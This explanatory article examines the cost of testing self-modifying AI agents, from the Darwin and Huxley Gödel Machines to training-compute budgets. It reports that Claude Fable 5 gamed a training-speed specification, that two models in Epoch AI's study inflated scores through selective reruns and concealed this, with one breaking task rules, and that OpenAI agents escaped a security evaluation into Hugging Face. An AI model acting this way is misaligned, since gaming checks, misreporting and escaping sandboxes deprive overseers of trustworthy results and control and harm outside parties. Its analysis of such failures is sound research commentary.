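The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at improving its own code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine drops this assumption. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by the combined performance of its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also points out that an agent's current score and its capacity for further improvement can diverge.

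Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants average 48%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 55%. A scores higher on an ordinary benchmark, but B is the better starting point for further changes. B might solve tasks clumsily but keep clear records of its mistakes, which help it make better changes.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the system has to estimate it from the ones it has already tested. A new agent has no tested descendants to base an estimate on.

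This makes a trial more expensive for an agent that has to choose a successor. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $350 each, judging one modification by five descendants would add $1,750 to the $350 for the modified version itself. A search with an archive can spread this expense because it would test the descendants anyway, but the chess robot would have to build and test routines it might never use to find out which one would lead to better routines later.

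### What the programs of 2026 add

The *Mendel Gödel Machine* tries to get more information from the same number of task evaluations by comparing how several agents handled the same task. Such a comparison can indicate why one agent succeeded where another failed, whereas total scores only rank the agents.

Dream-RSI runs fewer new trials by simulating trials from the records of earlier searches. It changes its policy for choosing what to explore, but not the underlying coding agent. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that replaying a stored history adds no independent information. The system can learn to use its past results better, but, like GOLEM's predictors, it can't use those results to learn about a kind of change it has never tried.

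Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, can also edit the procedure that produces modifications. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents' gains extend across domains, which is stronger evidence of general improvement than a higher score on one coding benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers kept its search process fixed to save money, and warned that evolving that process might require exponentially more computing. A single test of coding ability can't measure the value of a change to the search process, because that value appears only over many later modifications.

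Live-SWE-Agent comes closest to skipping the trial. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as a software agent that changes its surrounding code, especially its tools, while working on a problem. The agent can find out almost at once whether a new tool helps with that problem, but the result is much weaker evidence about whether to keep the tool for years.

### Changes that require training

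All these programs leave the language model unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves retraining to future work because it takes so much computing. An agent can test a new tool as soon as it has written it, but testing a new training method requires training a model first.

Some training experiments are very small. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports tests in which AI models tried to speed up the training of a tiny image classifier. The existing method took 1.98 seconds on one graphics processor, so an agent could run about 1,800 trials in an hour. As the title indicates, Claude Fable 5 set a new record but also gamed the specification, so short trials did not guarantee trustworthy results.

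Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes a larger exercise, PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to turn a raw language model into a useful one. Agents could do this, though less well than people. OpenRSI, a project that tests AI agents on developing models, lists much larger tasks:

| Experiment | GPU time |
|---|---|
| Training the tiny image classifier once | 2 seconds |
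| One attempt at PostTrainBench | 10 hours |
| One run of OpenRSI's image-generation task | 5,815 hours |
| One run of OpenRSI's pre-training task | 18,432 hours |
| One run of OpenRSI's post-training task | 20,864 hours |

The pre-training task uses over 30 million times as much GPU time as training the classifier, and even that task involves models of at most about 2.5 billion parameters. An agent can try changes on small models first and test only the most promising ones on large models, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with benchmark tasks. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and the only direct way to find out is to train the large one.

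A full-scale trial of a very large model could be extremely expensive. Suppose that training the model takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. One H100, a GPU widely used for training, would take about 7 million hours if it performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, the trial would cost about $14 million.

### Epoch AI's experiment

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could spend a realistic experimental budget well. They asked two models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model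 had seen the paper that introduced that technique.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and part of the improvement came from changes outside the task's rules. At similar training times, the changes within the rules achieved only 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation in the results. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

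If the results are normally distributed, the best of ten runs of a worthless method will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Stockfish's developers limit repeated attempts for this reason. An agent that both runs the trials and chooses which to report can therefore raise its score without improving its method, and a larger budget lets it raise the score further. Owen and Bye concluded that a human would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which adds skilled labour to the cost of verification.

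GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had evidently memorised details of the human method, got the highest score by implementing only part of it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. An agent may thus reject a good change because it implemented the change badly, which lowers *s*, the chance that a good change passes.

A study of more open-ended research suggests that a larger budget would not have solved the problem. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that two agents each had six days and $3,000 for model fees to investigate a question from an unpublished paper. They ran hundreds of experiments but spent less than half the money. The original researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents' automated reviewers had found many of the same faults, but the agents mostly failed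 to fix them and kept following unpromising ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, contrasts the agents' results with recent progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

### Inside the companies

AI developers have much larger budgets, and their agents now do a good deal of experimental work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involve launching them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, as the company's supply of compute grew. It adds that compute could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

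Little is known about how much of this computing goes to trials. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting of the compute that leading companies devote to AI-directed experiments, and no publicly disclosed system that designs its own successors. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives a partial figure for Anthropic. In one week of July 2026, 6% of the company's AI research and development compute went to safety work, which includes evaluations as well as research on alignment and on how models work internally.

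Testing finished agents is also becoming more expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluating several agents on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars in model fees. Evaluators also have to examine everything an agent did, because the final result doesn't show whether it took a shortcut.

### Failed trials and long use

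The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some support to the claim that a failed trial does no lasting harm. Nearly half of its new agents had lost the ability to edit code, and the system discarded them. Every agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour. But these agents were much less capable than the best agents of 2026, and their task gave them little reason to leave the sandbox.

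In July 2026, more capable agents from OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened security. No agent had built these as its own successors, but an agent testing such successors would need a sandbox that could contain them.

There is little evidence for the claim that a trial is short compared with the period of use, because the developers stopped once they had measured the final versions. One can still estimate how much use would repay the testing. The best SWE-bench agent solves about 30 more tasks in every 100 than the original. If each extra solution is worth $10, the $22,000 run pays for itself after about 7,300 tasks, ignoring the higher running costs of some improved agents. A large software company might complete that many tasks quickly.

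But the improved agent may not stay in use for long. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that newer language models can do well on current coding benchmarks with simpler code around them, so a better model could make some of the agent's improvements unnecessary. That would leave less time to recover the cost of testing and less time for a hidden fault to appear. An agent that meant to keep its successor for 20 years would need evidence about late faults and gradual drift, which a two-week run ending in a benchmark score doesn't provide.
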